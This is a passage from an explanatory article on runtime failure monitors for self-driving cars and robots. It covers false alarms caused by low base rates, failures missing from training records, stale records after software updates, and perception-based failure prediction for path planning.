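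The highway test also shows the base-rate problem in measured data. Only 2.7% of frames came within three seconds of a collision. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, the full monitor flagged 47% of those frames, and 20% of its alarms were correct. A quarter of these simulated runs ended in a collision. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so far fewer alarms would be correct there.

### Failures missing from the records

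A monitor that learns from past failures has no basis for predicting a new kind of failure. According to TUM's press release, the BMW system recognises a critical situation only if similar ones have occurred before. Cheng and colleagues partly address this by searching the simulator for cases where their monitor is wrong and retraining it on them. In highway scenarios with collisions that the original monitor had missed, retraining raised the share of dangerous frames the monitor caught from 25% to 40%. But the search varies only settings that someone has listed, such as the positions and speeds of six other vehicles, so it can't produce an overturned boat trailer unless someone has included one.

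The records also cover only what the people who compiled them count as a failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested safety monitors that respond to collision risk. The cars in the test had faulty mission planning, which could make them miss a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. The monitors detected none of the missions that had become impossible to complete.

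A black-box alarm also doesn't identify the part at fault. Hecker and colleagues found it hard to tell why their predictor rated a scene as hazardous. Engineers can investigate afterwards in a simulator, where the true positions of all objects are known. *MoDitector* (2025) generates collisions caused by errors in a chosen module, such as a wrong prediction that another car will stay in its lane or a delay in control. This helps engineers decide what to repair, but it doesn't help a driver who has just received an alarm.

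Every software update makes the records less relevant. Suppose most of a car's 2,500 recorded takeovers happened at junctions and an update fixes the cause. The old monitor will keep raising alarms at junctions, and its training data will contain no examples of any failures that the update introduces. If the improved car needs one takeover per 100 hours, collecting another 2,500 takes 250,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day could collect them in a month, but a small developer could not. Alarms also change the new records, because when a driver takes over after an alarm, nobody finds out whether the car would have failed without the takeover.

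### Combining component estimates with failure records

Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, combine the two approaches for a mobile robot. They argue that serious failures are too rare to train a network that goes straight from camera images to the probability of failure, since it would just memorise the few examples. They split the problem in two:

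P(failure | image) = ∫ P(failure | φ) · P(φ | image) dφ

Here φ is a set of features that indicate where perception is likely to go wrong. A network can learn these features from a lot of data, because perception errors are common and a depth camera can supply the correct answers automatically. A second model then needs only a few failures to learn which perception errors matter for the task. The robot uses this model's predictions to choose its route, and Rabiee and colleagues report over 80% fewer navigation failures than with a planner that doesn't use the predicted perception errors.

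In the self-driving car, the detector's errors at night could serve as φ, and the second model would then learn from takeovers that mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian matters less than missing the cyclist. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes a related approach. It first identifies which perception module has failed, then generates scenes that could really be in front of the car and estimates how dangerous the planned path would be in them.

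Both methods start from perception, so they would miss a failure like Uber's one-second braking delay. A monitor such as EvoEye, which also monitors planning and control, has a better chance of catching such a failure if the records contain similar cases. For cases unlike anything in the records, engineers could add an alarm based on novelty or ensemble disagreement. FIPER's results suggest that treating every such alarm as a predicted failure would stop the system far too often. The car could instead slow down slightly and save the recording for someone to label. The labeled recordings would give the failure predictor examples it lacks.
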